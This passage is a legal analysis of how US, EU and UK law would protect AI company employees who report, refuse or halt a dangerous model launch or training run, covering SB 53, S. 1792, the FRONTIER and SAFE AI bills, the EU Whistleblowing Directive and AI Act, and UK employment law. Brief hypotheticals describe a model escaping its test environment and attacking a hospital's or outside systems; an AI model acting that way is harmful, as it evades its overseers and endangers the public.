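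The section also lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where the employee lives or where the employer has its principal place of business. Courts use separate rules to decide which state's law governs the case.

New Jersey's courts, for example, apply the law of the state with the greatest interest in the issue. Stein described the case of an American who lived in Switzerland and worked for a Swiss subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. He said he was fired for refusing to bribe a Swiss official, and that the parent company in New Jersey had ordered both the bribe and the dismissal. The court applied New Jersey law, largely because of the parent's alleged role and because the drug involved might have reached patients in New Jersey.

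The San Francisco company could make a similar argument for California law if its executives there had ordered the launch and the dismissal. But the case for New York law would be strong, since the state has an obvious interest in protecting people who work there. The company might also cite a clause in the engineer's contract choosing California law. Such a clause may not cover statutory claims, and courts can decline to enforce one that would remove an important protection provided by the state where the employee works.

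An engineer in the San Francisco office would find it much harder to use New York's law. The company will offer the model to people in New York, so the danger exists there too, but that is unlikely to be enough. Mehlman could rely on New Jersey's act, although the people at risk lived in Japan, because he worked in New Jersey and Mobil dismissed him there. Stein reasoned that "the wrongful conduct is the employer's retaliatory action", which implies that where the company dismisses the engineer matters more than where the model could cause harm.

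Remote work makes the answer less certain. A court could have reasons to apply either state's law to an engineer who lives in New York, reports to a manager in California and spends part of each month in both states. The result is clearer for someone who works in only one state. If an engineer in Manhattan and another in San Francisco both declined to start the deployment in variant two, for the same reasons, the company could probably lawfully dismiss only the one in San Francisco.

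## Would the proposed federal laws protect refusal or halting?

The bills before Congress in December 2026 would mostly protect people who give information. A bill on federal contractors would expressly protect some refusals, and several bills on frontier AI would help refusers indirectly by making more kinds of work illegal. An engineer who refuses to work on a lawful but dangerous launch may fare differently in New York than in California, and Congress could end that difference with a single national rule.

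### What "any lawful act" covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, is the most direct proposal. Six senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and H.R. 3460 is its counterpart in the House. It would forbid an employer to punish a person because of "any lawful act" done:

- in giving information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress
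- in starting, testifying in or assisting an official investigation or proceeding
- in giving information to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

The phrase "any lawful act" covers only acts that are part of giving information or helping an investigation. It probably protects the steps around a disclosure, such as lawfully gathering test results or meeting an investigator. It doesn't easily cover an engineer who leaves a task undone, even though declining to start a deployment breaks no law.

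The False Claims Act, an older federal statute that penalises fraud against the government, uses similar words to S. 1792 but goes further. It protects lawful acts in support of a fraud case "or other efforts to stop" a violation, and S. 1792 has no equivalent to the quoted phrase. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who refuses to sign a false invoice can argue that the refusal was such an effort.

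The bill broadly protects people who do give information. It covers employees and independent contractors in any role, at companies of any size. They may report a violation of federal law connected with AI. They may also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, if the danger is substantial and specific and threatens national security or the public's health or safety. A reasonable belief is enough, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

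But S. 1792 doesn't cover violations of state law. In variant one of the example, where the framework still contains the promise, the launch violates SB 53, a California statute, so an analyst who reported only that violation would have no protection under the bill. Explaining why the launch was dangerous could protect the analyst in both variants, because the danger is the same whether or not the company has deleted the test.

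The engineer's written explanation to a manager and the safety lead's note on the missing approval would both count as giving information. The company could still argue that it punished the refusal or the veto, not the message. S. 1792 borrows its rules on proof from the whistleblower law for airline workers, and those rules follow the same two steps as California's. An engineer who refuses and explains would therefore face much the same argument over the same-decision defence as under California's law.

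The on-call engineer would have trouble claiming protection under the bill, because stopping a deployment isn't giving information, and if the engineer had no authority to stop it, the company will say that the act wasn't lawful either. There may be a narrow exception if a federal investigator asked for evidence and the engineer paused a job to keep it from overwriting the logs, since the pause could count as "assisting in" the investigation. That exception would not help someone who stopped the job because the model was dangerous.

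A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The airline procedure gives people only 90 days to complain, a deadline that is easy to overlook because S. 1792 allows years for the later lawsuit. Someone who wins would get the job back, compensation and double the lost pay. No contract could take these rights away, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration first.

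### How the whistleblower section fell out of the main House bill

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much larger proposal. The contents list of the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes a section 113, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", the same heading S. 1792 uses for its main section. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft took its whistleblower provisions from earlier bipartisan legislation. Section 113 therefore probably protects disclosures in the same way as S. 1792 and leaves out refusal. Amendment 6115 to the 2026 defence bill was another possible route to AI whistleblower protection.

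Seven weeks later the sponsors replaced part of the draft with a narrower bill. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains no protection for employees.

The omission may reflect committee jurisdiction more than policy. A sponsor's announcement on the website Capitol Releases describes the bill as an updated version of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, and S. 1792 assigns retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor rather than Commerce.

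The July bill would let any member of the public, including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. But it wouldn't stop a company from punishing an employee it identified as the source of a report. The channel also covers only incidents that have already happened, so it wouldn't help an analyst who wants to prevent a launch.

Three newer proposals were under discussion in December 2026. The first was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The second was the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The third was the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A release that Targeted News Service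 dates to 2 December announced its draft text.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and mentions no protection for employees. This is only weak evidence that the bills lack a whistleblower section, because a short overview could easily leave one out. If any of the bills has one, the engineer's position will depend on whether it covers refusing work as well as disclosing information.

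In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders setting out the minimum a federal AI law must include to win their support: binding government safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and freedom for states to go further. The letter does not include whistleblower protections in that minimum, but lists them among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

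### New duties would make more refusals lawful

A federal AI law could protect engineers who refuse work even if it never mentions employees. Most state refusal clauses, including California's section 1102.5(c), protect people who decline to take part in illegal work, including work that violates federal law. Each new federal duty on AI companies would therefore expand what an employee may safely refuse to do.

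The July FRONTIER text, much like SB 53, would require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. If management ordered a launch that broke the framework, the launch would violate a federal statute. An engineer in Florida could then rely on that state's refusal clause, even though Florida has no comparable AI law. The engineer would have to be right about what the framework required, as in California today.

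The bill would count a developer as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. SB 53 requires $500 million in annual revenue. The federal test would cover companies that spend heavily on training before they have much to sell, so some engineers whom the SB 53 argument doesn't cover would have a framework to cite.

A company could still change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, as in variant two. But the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. If those regulations required a safeguard test before deployment, management couldn't make the launch legal by removing the test from the framework. If they required only a description of the company's approach to testing, the result in variant two would be the same as it is now.

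The July text also has a simpler prohibition, and this one covers training. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, which lists details such as its owners and contact information. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed, so an engineer could quickly check it and refuse to start a run if the company was missing. But the statement doesn't cover how dangerous the run is, and the company could fix the problem by filing it.

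According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. An engineer would still depend largely on what the company had chosen to promise.

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This would help employees in states that protect a refusal only if the work is actually illegal, because a judge can easily find out whether a company had approval at launch but may struggle to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

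Approval could also weaken the legal position of an engineer who thought the regulator had made a mistake. The launch would then be legal, so only a danger trigger could protect the engineer, and the company would argue in court that government experts had reviewed the same evidence and disagreed. New Jersey's Supreme Court similarly relied partly on the government's review of new drugs when it ruled against Grace Pierce, the doctor in the saccharin case. MONITOR would give AI companies the same argument by writing into law what Hashim and colleagues describe as the Trump administration's current approach.

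The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the proposals, requiring models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, could limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into development, and could require a specified level of human oversight.

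These powers matter for refusals during training because SB 53 has no rule that stops a run, so an engineer in California needs the company's framework to contain one. Under SAFE, a run that exceeded a federal limit would be illegal regardless of the framework. If the regulator had set that limit as a number, an engineer who refused to continue the run could cite the number instead of relying on an opinion about the model.

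SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would be less useful to an engineer who refuses to help launch a model, because making a company pay for harm doesn't necessarily make the launch a violation. A court in California or Florida could hold that the engineer had refused lawful, if financially risky, work.

### When the government orders a halt

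All three current bills would let the government block dangerous models. The July FRONTIER text shows in detail how that power could work. Its section 8 would help employees who refuse work more than any other part of the bill.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would normally run as follows:

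1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect once the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company may ask for an expedited hearing within ten days.
4. If the Secretary then makes a full written finding, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding.

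The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and "any other person" who has actual notice of the order and "acts in concert or participation with" them in the suspended work. Unlike the federal court rule on injunctions, the bill doesn't list employees, but "any other person" is broad enough to include an engineer who knows about the order and keeps the training run going.

Anyone bound by the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day they violated it. A person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, and so could a manager who wilfully directed someone else to break it.

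An engineer who refused to continue a run suspended by an emergency order would have an unusually strong claim. SB 53 puts the duty to follow a framework on the company, so the company can argue that an engineer who starts a deployment breaks no law. An emergency order would put a duty on the engineer too. Even the narrow Texas rule on refusing to commit a crime might apply, because wilfully defying an emergency order would be a crime.

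Defying an order would also violate a federal statute, because section 8 penalises anyone who violates an order. This answers a possible objection from a company that section 1102.5(c) covers only statutes and regulations, and an order is neither. The objection would not arise under New York's section 740, which defines "law, rule or regulation" to include administrative orders.

Few companies would openly defy an order that carried a prison sentence, so disputes would more often concern what the order covered. Unless it provided otherwise, an order would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. Suppose a company under an order starts training a smaller model, partly on text the suspended model generated. If an engineer refuses to help and is wrong that this part is substantial, California's refusal clause would not protect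 the refusal. The engineer would have to rely on having reported the suspected breach.

Employees might also not know which orders were in force. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders, so an engineer might hear of a provisional order only by rumour, or keep refusing work after it had lapsed. Each order would set a timetable for compliance, so some work might stay lawful for a few days while the company wound it down.

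An on-call engineer who ends a run that has been ordered suspended would be in a stronger legal position than under any law discussed so far. Refusal clauses still protect only declining to act, but California's public-policy claim also covers people dismissed for performing a legal obligation. An engineer bound by the order could argue that ending the run was the way to obey it. The company would reply that the engineer could have obeyed by simply stopping work on the run. That reply is weaker if the engineer was the only person on duty and the run would otherwise have continued all night.

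None of this helps until the Secretary acts, and the Secretary needs information about the danger to do so. The July text would require the outside bodies that assess the largest developers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. An employee who saw the danger first could alert the department, but would need another law, such as section 1102.5(b) or S. 1792, for protection from retaliation.

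### Effects on state law

A federal law could also take protection away if it overrode state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The proposals differ widely on this.

S. 1792 contains no preemption clause, so it would add to the protections in SB 53, section 1102.5 and New York's section 740. An employee could use whichever law fit best.

The Great American AI Act draft included a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper reads the clause as leaving laws of general applicability in place but possibly overriding the three state laws on frontier developers, those of California, New York and Illinois. The analyst would then have gained federal protection for disclosures, but the engineer could have lost the state duty that makes breaking a framework illegal. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock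 of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its preemption of state laws made it "net-negative as written".

The July FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, has a narrower clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It expressly exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so section 1102.5 and section 740 would remain in force.

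It is less clear whether SB 53 would survive. Its duties to publish a framework and report incidents fall within the three areas. But its duty to comply with a framework is not obviously a disclosure, and "new" might mean that the clause does not apply to laws already in force. The whistleblower section may also survive, because it concerns disclosures by employees and the clause refers to disclosures "by a developer". But the section lets employees report breaches of SB 53's other duties, so it would lose much of its value if a court struck those duties down.

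The bill's preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but companies would then have up to a year to adopt a federal framework. If the clause did override SB 53's duty to comply, an engineer in California could have no state or federal framework duty on which to base a refusal during that time.

The three newest proposals avoid these problems. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of them overrides stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". An engineer could then rely on whichever duty the launch violated, federal or state.

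### The contractors bill would protect some refusals

The bill that expressly protects refusal is H.R. 5578, the U.S. House's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). It covers federal contractors and their employees, and was not written for AI. Robert Garcia, a Democrat, and James Comer, a Republican, sponsored it.

Two existing statutes protect federal contractors' employees who disclose certain kinds of misconduct or danger, but neither mentions refusing work. Section 4701 of title 10 of the United States Code applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 applies to the rest. Both cover information about a violation of law related to a contract, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee may disclose it to Congress, an inspector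 general, a law enforcement agency or a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct, among others.

These statutes may already help the analyst. As worded, they require a reported violation of law to be related to the contract, but they do not require this of a reported danger. An analyst at a company with a federal contract could therefore be protected for reporting the danger in variant two, even if the model had nothing to do with the government's work. The company would probably argue that a law about contractors covers only matters related to their contracts, and a court might agree.

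The House bill would add a refusal clause to both statutes. The clause would protect "refusing to obey an order" if obeying would require the person to break a law, rule or regulation "related to any contract" or grant, including subcontracts and subgrants.

Most of that wording comes from section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5, which protects a federal employee who refuses an order that would require them to violate "a law, rule, or regulation". The section originally covered only orders to violate "a law". Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he thought the order broke the government's purchasing regulations. He lost in 2016, when a federal appeals court held in *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* that "a law" meant a statute, so an order to break a regulation didn't count. Congress added "rule, or regulation" in 2017.

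The contractors bill copies the wider version, which matters because much of the law on government contracts is in regulations. An AI engineer would still face several obstacles.

The order must require the engineer personally to break the law, whereas California's clause protects refusal to take part in an activity that would result in a violation, whoever commits it. If a framework duty falls only on the company, an engineer who follows an instruction to start a deployment may not be violating anything. An emergency order that also binds the engineer would solve this problem if it counted as law related to a contract.

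The refusal clause also has no reasonable-belief standard, although the disclosure clause directly below it protects information that a person "reasonably believes" is evidence of wrongdoing. A court would probably treat the difference as deliberate, as the California Court of Appeal did with section 1102.5. The refusal clause would then not protect an engineer whose belief was reasonable but mistaken.

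The biggest limit is the phrase "related to any contract". Suppose a company must test a model's safeguards before delivering it to an agency, and a manager orders an engineer to certify a test that nobody ran. Knowingly giving the government a false certificate is illegal and plainly relates to the contract, so the clause would protect a refusal to sign. If the manager instead orders the engineer to release the untested model to the public, the launch may break SB 53, but SB 53 has no particular connection with the contract. The engineer could argue that the launch relates to the contract because the company sells the agency access to the same model. That argument is stronger if the launch also changes the version the agency uses.

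Breaking a term of the contract may not be enough either, because a contract is not a law, rule or regulation. An engineer would need to find a regulation that required the company to honour the term, or a false statement by the company that it had done so.

A court would be reluctant to read the refusal clause for civilian contractors as a general right to refuse, because the whole section is about people who work on federal contracts and grants. A lawyer might still argue for a broader reading, since the refusal clause refers to "any contract" while the disclosure clause refers to "any Federal contract". Read literally, the refusal clause could cover a law related to a purely commercial deal.

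### Which AI companies the bill would reach

By July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Such agreements change, so an employee would have to check which ones the company held when the dispute arose.

The form of the agreement also matters. OpenAI's award went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, under an "other transaction" agreement. Agencies use these agreements for prototypes because they are exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. The company could argue that such an agreement isn't a "contract", or that an engineer on the parent company's payroll doesn't work for the contractor. The House bill doesn't address either argument.

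The statutes also exclude a contractor's employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities, and the bill leaves that exception in place. An engineer working on a model for such an agency would have to use separate channels for such a disclosure.

The bill is otherwise broad. A "protected individual" would include former employees punished for what they did before leaving, people who provide personal services under contract, and the contractors themselves. A company could therefore claim protection from reprisal if it refused an agency's order to break a law related to its contract, and so could an engineer who refused the same order from a manager.

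The bill would also declare that no federal official has authority to request a reprisal. At present, a company can sometimes defend a reprisal by showing that an official with the necessary authority directed it. The bill would let the agency head propose discipline, after an inspector general's investigation, for an official whose request led to a reprisal. This could matter to an AI engineer whose refusal annoyed the government customer more than the employer, for example by delaying a delivery to the military.

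The clause would rarely protect someone who halts work. It could protect a safety lead who refused an order to sign a false approval, even if the missing signature blocked the delivery. But it would cover the on-call engineer who stopped a deployment only if the engineer had disobeyed an order to let it run, and that order had required the engineer personally to break a law related to a contract.

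### What happens when this Congress ends

The House passed its version of the contractors bill on 20 July 2026, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate had passed similar bills, S. 874 and S. 4631. Before a bill can become law, both chambers must pass the same text and send it to the President, so one chamber has to accept the other's bill or both have to agree on a compromise.

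The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not completed this process by then expires. The contractors bill, S. 1792 and the frontier AI bills would all have to start again, with new numbers and new votes. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so it would have less progress to repeat.

Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January. Democrats lead all three current frontier proposals, and one Republican, Maloy, backs SAFE. Even if the SAFE draft became law, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. Before the middle of 2028, an engineer probably could not refuse a run for exceeding a federal limit.

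## What do EU and UK law protect?

Employers in the European Union and the United Kingdom generally need a reason to dismiss an established employee, so the four employees in the example would start from a stronger position in Paris or London than in San Francisco. But European whistleblower law, like SB 53, protects people who give information, so an employee who refuses or halts work may get more help from health and safety law, particularly in the UK.

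### What the EU directive counts as a report

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblowing Directive, sets minimum standards that EU member states must write into their own laws. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, public health and the security of information systems. A breach can be unlawful conduct or conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, so exploiting a loophole may count.

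Article 5 of the EU Whistleblower Directive defines a report as "the oral or written communication of information on breaches". The information may be a reasonable suspicion, and the breach may be one that is "very likely to occur". An analyst can therefore report a launch that management has ordered but not yet carried out. It is less certain that an analyst could do so under SB 53.

The Directive covers many more people than SB 53. Contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former employees can all qualify, whatever their role.

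Article 6 protects a person only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope, and used one of the Directive's routes. They may use the company's internal channel, which firms with 50 or more workers must have, or go straight to an authority.

The Directive protects going public in fewer circumstances. It does so if the person has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. It also does so if the person reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible. An employee might rely on this if a company was about to publish a dangerous model's weights in breach of EU law, since nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. The Directive also allows public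 disclosure where an authority may be colluding with the company or where reporting to it would risk retaliation.

The Directive protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which concerns formal reporting channels. If an engineer explains a refusal only to the manager who ordered the launch, that message may not qualify unless national law is more generous, whereas in California telling a manager is enough. The engineer would be safer also sending the message through the official channel.

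### Why refusing and halting fall outside it

Article 19 of the Directive bans many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a transfer of duties and a bad reference. But the Directive defines retaliation as treatment "prompted by" a report or a public disclosure, so the definition doesn't cover an engineer dismissed purely for declining to start a deployment.

The immunities in Article 21 have the same limit. A person who reports properly is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Nor are they liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Article 21(4) leaves liability for other "acts or omissions" to the ordinary law if they are unrelated to the report or "not necessary for revealing a breach". Declining a task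 or stopping a deployment is not normally necessary to reveal a breach, so the ordinary law would normally decide whether the employee is liable for it.

Reporting first can still help someone who refuses. Under Article 21(5), if an employee proves that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer must show "duly justified grounds". A company would probably cite the refusal. The court would then apply national employment law to decide whether refusing that task justified dismissal, which the company would have trouble showing if the launch was illegal.

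The Directive does not prevent member states from protecting refusal too. Article 25 lets them adopt rules "more favourable to the rights of reporting persons", and Article 2 lets them extend protection to other areas or acts. There is no well-known example of a state doing so for refusal in its whistleblower law. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for AI whistleblowers on a Future of Life Institute website, describe national differences over public disclosure and gaps in how some states have implemented the Directive, but mention no right to refuse.

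France's main whistleblower statute, known as Sapin II and revised in 2022, covers information about "a threat or harm to the general interest" as well as violations of law. Unlike the Directive, it can therefore protect an analyst in Paris who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### How the AI Act connects to the Directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the text.

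The article took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission warned potential whistleblowers that until then they had "no legal protection against retaliation" if they broke a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Some reports could already qualify for protection if they also concerned another covered area, such as product safety or data protection.

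In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It leaves Article 87 unchanged and confirms 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The postponement matters little to staff who train frontier models, because the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

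An EU directive does not normally bind a private company directly, so an employee who sues one has to rely on the national law that implements the directive. Koivula and Koch warned before August 2026 that some member states might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. An employee in such a state would have to ask the court to read the existing law in line with Article 87 of the Act.

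The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in late November 2025. The channel is open to people with a professional connection to a model's developer, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

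Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. However, Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case on. Neither route suspends a launch while officials read the report.

### What could be the breach?

The most relevant duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so the model in the example qualifies. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a breach that an employee could report.

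The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show how they meet Article 55. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first add safeguards, withhold or restrict the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. By the time they release a model, they must also give the AI Office a report justifying the decision in detail.

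A signatory that breaches the code does not automatically violate the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". But if a signatory launches a model without reassessing the risk after the model's safeguards have failed their test, its staff have good evidence that it is not mitigating systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

Variant two is therefore less favourable to the company in the EU than in California. Article 55 does not depend on the company's framework, so a company that deleted the safety test would still have to mitigate the risk. Signatories to the code can choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them and include a safety margin. If a company dropped a test its model had not passed and did nothing else, an analyst could reasonably suspect it of breaking the AI Act.

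Training is harder to classify. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the Commission's guidelines apply the duties on general-purpose models from the start of pre-training, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. An employee who reported a dangerous training run could still be protected, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within its scope.

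The code also lists signs of a healthy "risk culture", including open challenge to decisions, enough independence for staff who assess risk, and no retaliation against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. The last item applies even when the danger involves no breach of law, but it covers only giving information. The code is voluntary, and employees cannot enforce these examples as rights. The examples could, however, help a safety lead argue that the company had agreed to tolerate strict assessments.

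### Acting on serious and imminent danger

EU health and safety law protects some acts that whistleblower law does not. The Framework Directive (Council of the European Communities, *Council Directive 89/391/EEC*, 1989) requires member states to protect workers in two situations.

Article 8(4) bars employers from penalising workers who leave their workstation or a dangerous area because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". This would cover a builder under a collapsing roof, but an engineer starting a deployment from a desk is not in such danger, even if the model may be dangerous to other people.

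Article 8(5) comes much closer to protecting a halt. It applies when workers cannot contact their immediate superior and there is serious and imminent danger to their own safety "and/or that of other persons". Workers must then be able to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, using their knowledge and "the technical means at their disposal". They may not be disadvantaged for doing so unless they were careless or negligent.

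Suppose a model in testing escapes its test environment and starts attacking a hospital's computers, and an on-call engineer who cannot reach a manager ends the run. A court could find that Article 8(5) covers this, because the danger is serious and immediate and the engineer has used the technical means available. The company would object that the Framework Directive's stated object is "the safety and health of workers at work", not the safety of patients elsewhere. The engineer's best answer is that Article 8(5) refers to "other persons".

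The launch in the example fits Article 8(5) less well. Management ordered it, so the engineer can presumably reach a manager and already knows what the manager will say. The harm may also be weeks away and depend on what users do with the model. Article 8(5) lets workers act when nobody is there to give instructions, but it doesn't clearly let them overrule instructions they have received.

Countries have put these rules into national law differently:

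- In France, articles L4131-1 and L4131-3 of the Labour Code let workers withdraw from a situation that they reasonably believe presents a grave and imminent danger to their own life or health. This right of withdrawal, the *droit de retrait*, does not cover danger to the public.
- In Germany, section 9 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act follows Article 8(5), including danger to other people when a superior is out of reach. Workers lose protection only if they took unsuitable measures deliberately or through gross negligence.

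Some Nordic countries go further by letting safety representatives stop dangerous work.

German law also gives some weight to conscience. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a research doctor at a drug company who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug, fearing that armed forces could use it in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer should not assign work that causes an avoidable conflict of conscience, but may be able to dismiss the employee if it has no other suitable work. Grace Pierce, who lost her case in New Jersey over the saccharin drug, might have done better under that rule, since her employer had reassigned her. An AI engineer in Germany could use the rule to refuse to work on even a lawful launch, if the company had other work to offer.

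### UK law on disclosures

The UK left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Whistleblowing Directive and has its own rules in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. They protect a worker who discloses information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include breach of a legal obligation and danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of law or threaten a minimum number of deaths.

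Section 43B(2) also covers failures outside the UK and breaches of foreign law. An analyst in London could therefore disclose that a launch will break SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure, though. Disclosing to the employer is straightforward, and so is disclosing to a regulator on the government's list of "prescribed persons" about a matter within its remit. A foreign authority such as the California Attorney General or the AI Office is unlikely to be on that list, so to be protected when disclosing to one, the analyst would probably have to meet stricter conditions, such as having raised the matter with the employer first and acting reasonably in all the circumstances.

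These provisions do not mention refusing or halting work, and they give little protection for conduct that goes beyond disclosure. In *Bolton School v Evans*, for example, the Court of Appeal treated a teacher's disclosure as separate from his breaking into the school's computer system.

### The UK's protection for "appropriate steps"

A different part of the same Act may protect the refusal or halt itself. Under *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 100* (1996), a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was that the employee took "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons" from a danger the employee reasonably believed was serious and imminent. Section 44 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996) provides matching protection against lesser penalties, such as suspension without pay. It has covered workers as well as employees since May 2021, according to Crossland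 Solicitors' *'Workers' to benefit from health and safety detriment protection*.

The UK introduced these protections to implement the Framework Directive, according to Brightmine's *Victimisation on health and safety grounds*. But section 100 is broader than the directive's Article 8(5) because it does not require the employee's superior to be out of reach, so an employee may be able to act against a manager's instructions.

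UK law can also protect an employee who refuses work to keep the public safe. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef who had worked at a restaurant for just over a month refused to cook partially defrosted chicken because he thought it could endanger public health, and he left the premises. The restaurant argued that "other persons" in the Act meant only fellow employees, and the employment tribunal agreed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found no such limit in the Act or the EU directive and sent the case back for a new hearing, according to *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a note on two cases by the trade union law firm Thompsons.

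In the other case in that note, a machine minder went home during a night shift because a colleague had become abusive. His employer argued that "danger" meant only danger from the workplace itself. The tribunal rejected that as well, calling the statute's words "quite general".

Together, these rulings give a serious argument to an AI engineer in London who, like the chef, refuses to supply something that may harm the public. The engineer needs no minimum period of service to bring the claim and doesn't have to show that the launch is illegal.

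Imminence is the main obstacle. In *Masiak*, a customer might have eaten the chicken that evening. If a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, someone still has to find them, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory, so a tribunal could decide that the danger is serious but not imminent. The argument for imminence is stronger for a model that can act by itself, especially if it has already attacked outside systems during testing. There is no known ruling on software released to the public.

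The steps must also be appropriate. Section 100(2) requires tribunals to consider all the circumstances, including the employee's knowledge and the facilities and advice available at the time. Pausing a deployment that a colleague can restart in minutes would be easier to defend than deleting the model's weights. An engineer who had time to consult the safety team but didn't would have to explain why.

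Even then, the employer has a defence under section 100(3) if the steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed someone for taking them. An engineer who cut off a service that hospitals relied on, without checking who was using it, could lose for that reason.

### The four employees in Paris and London

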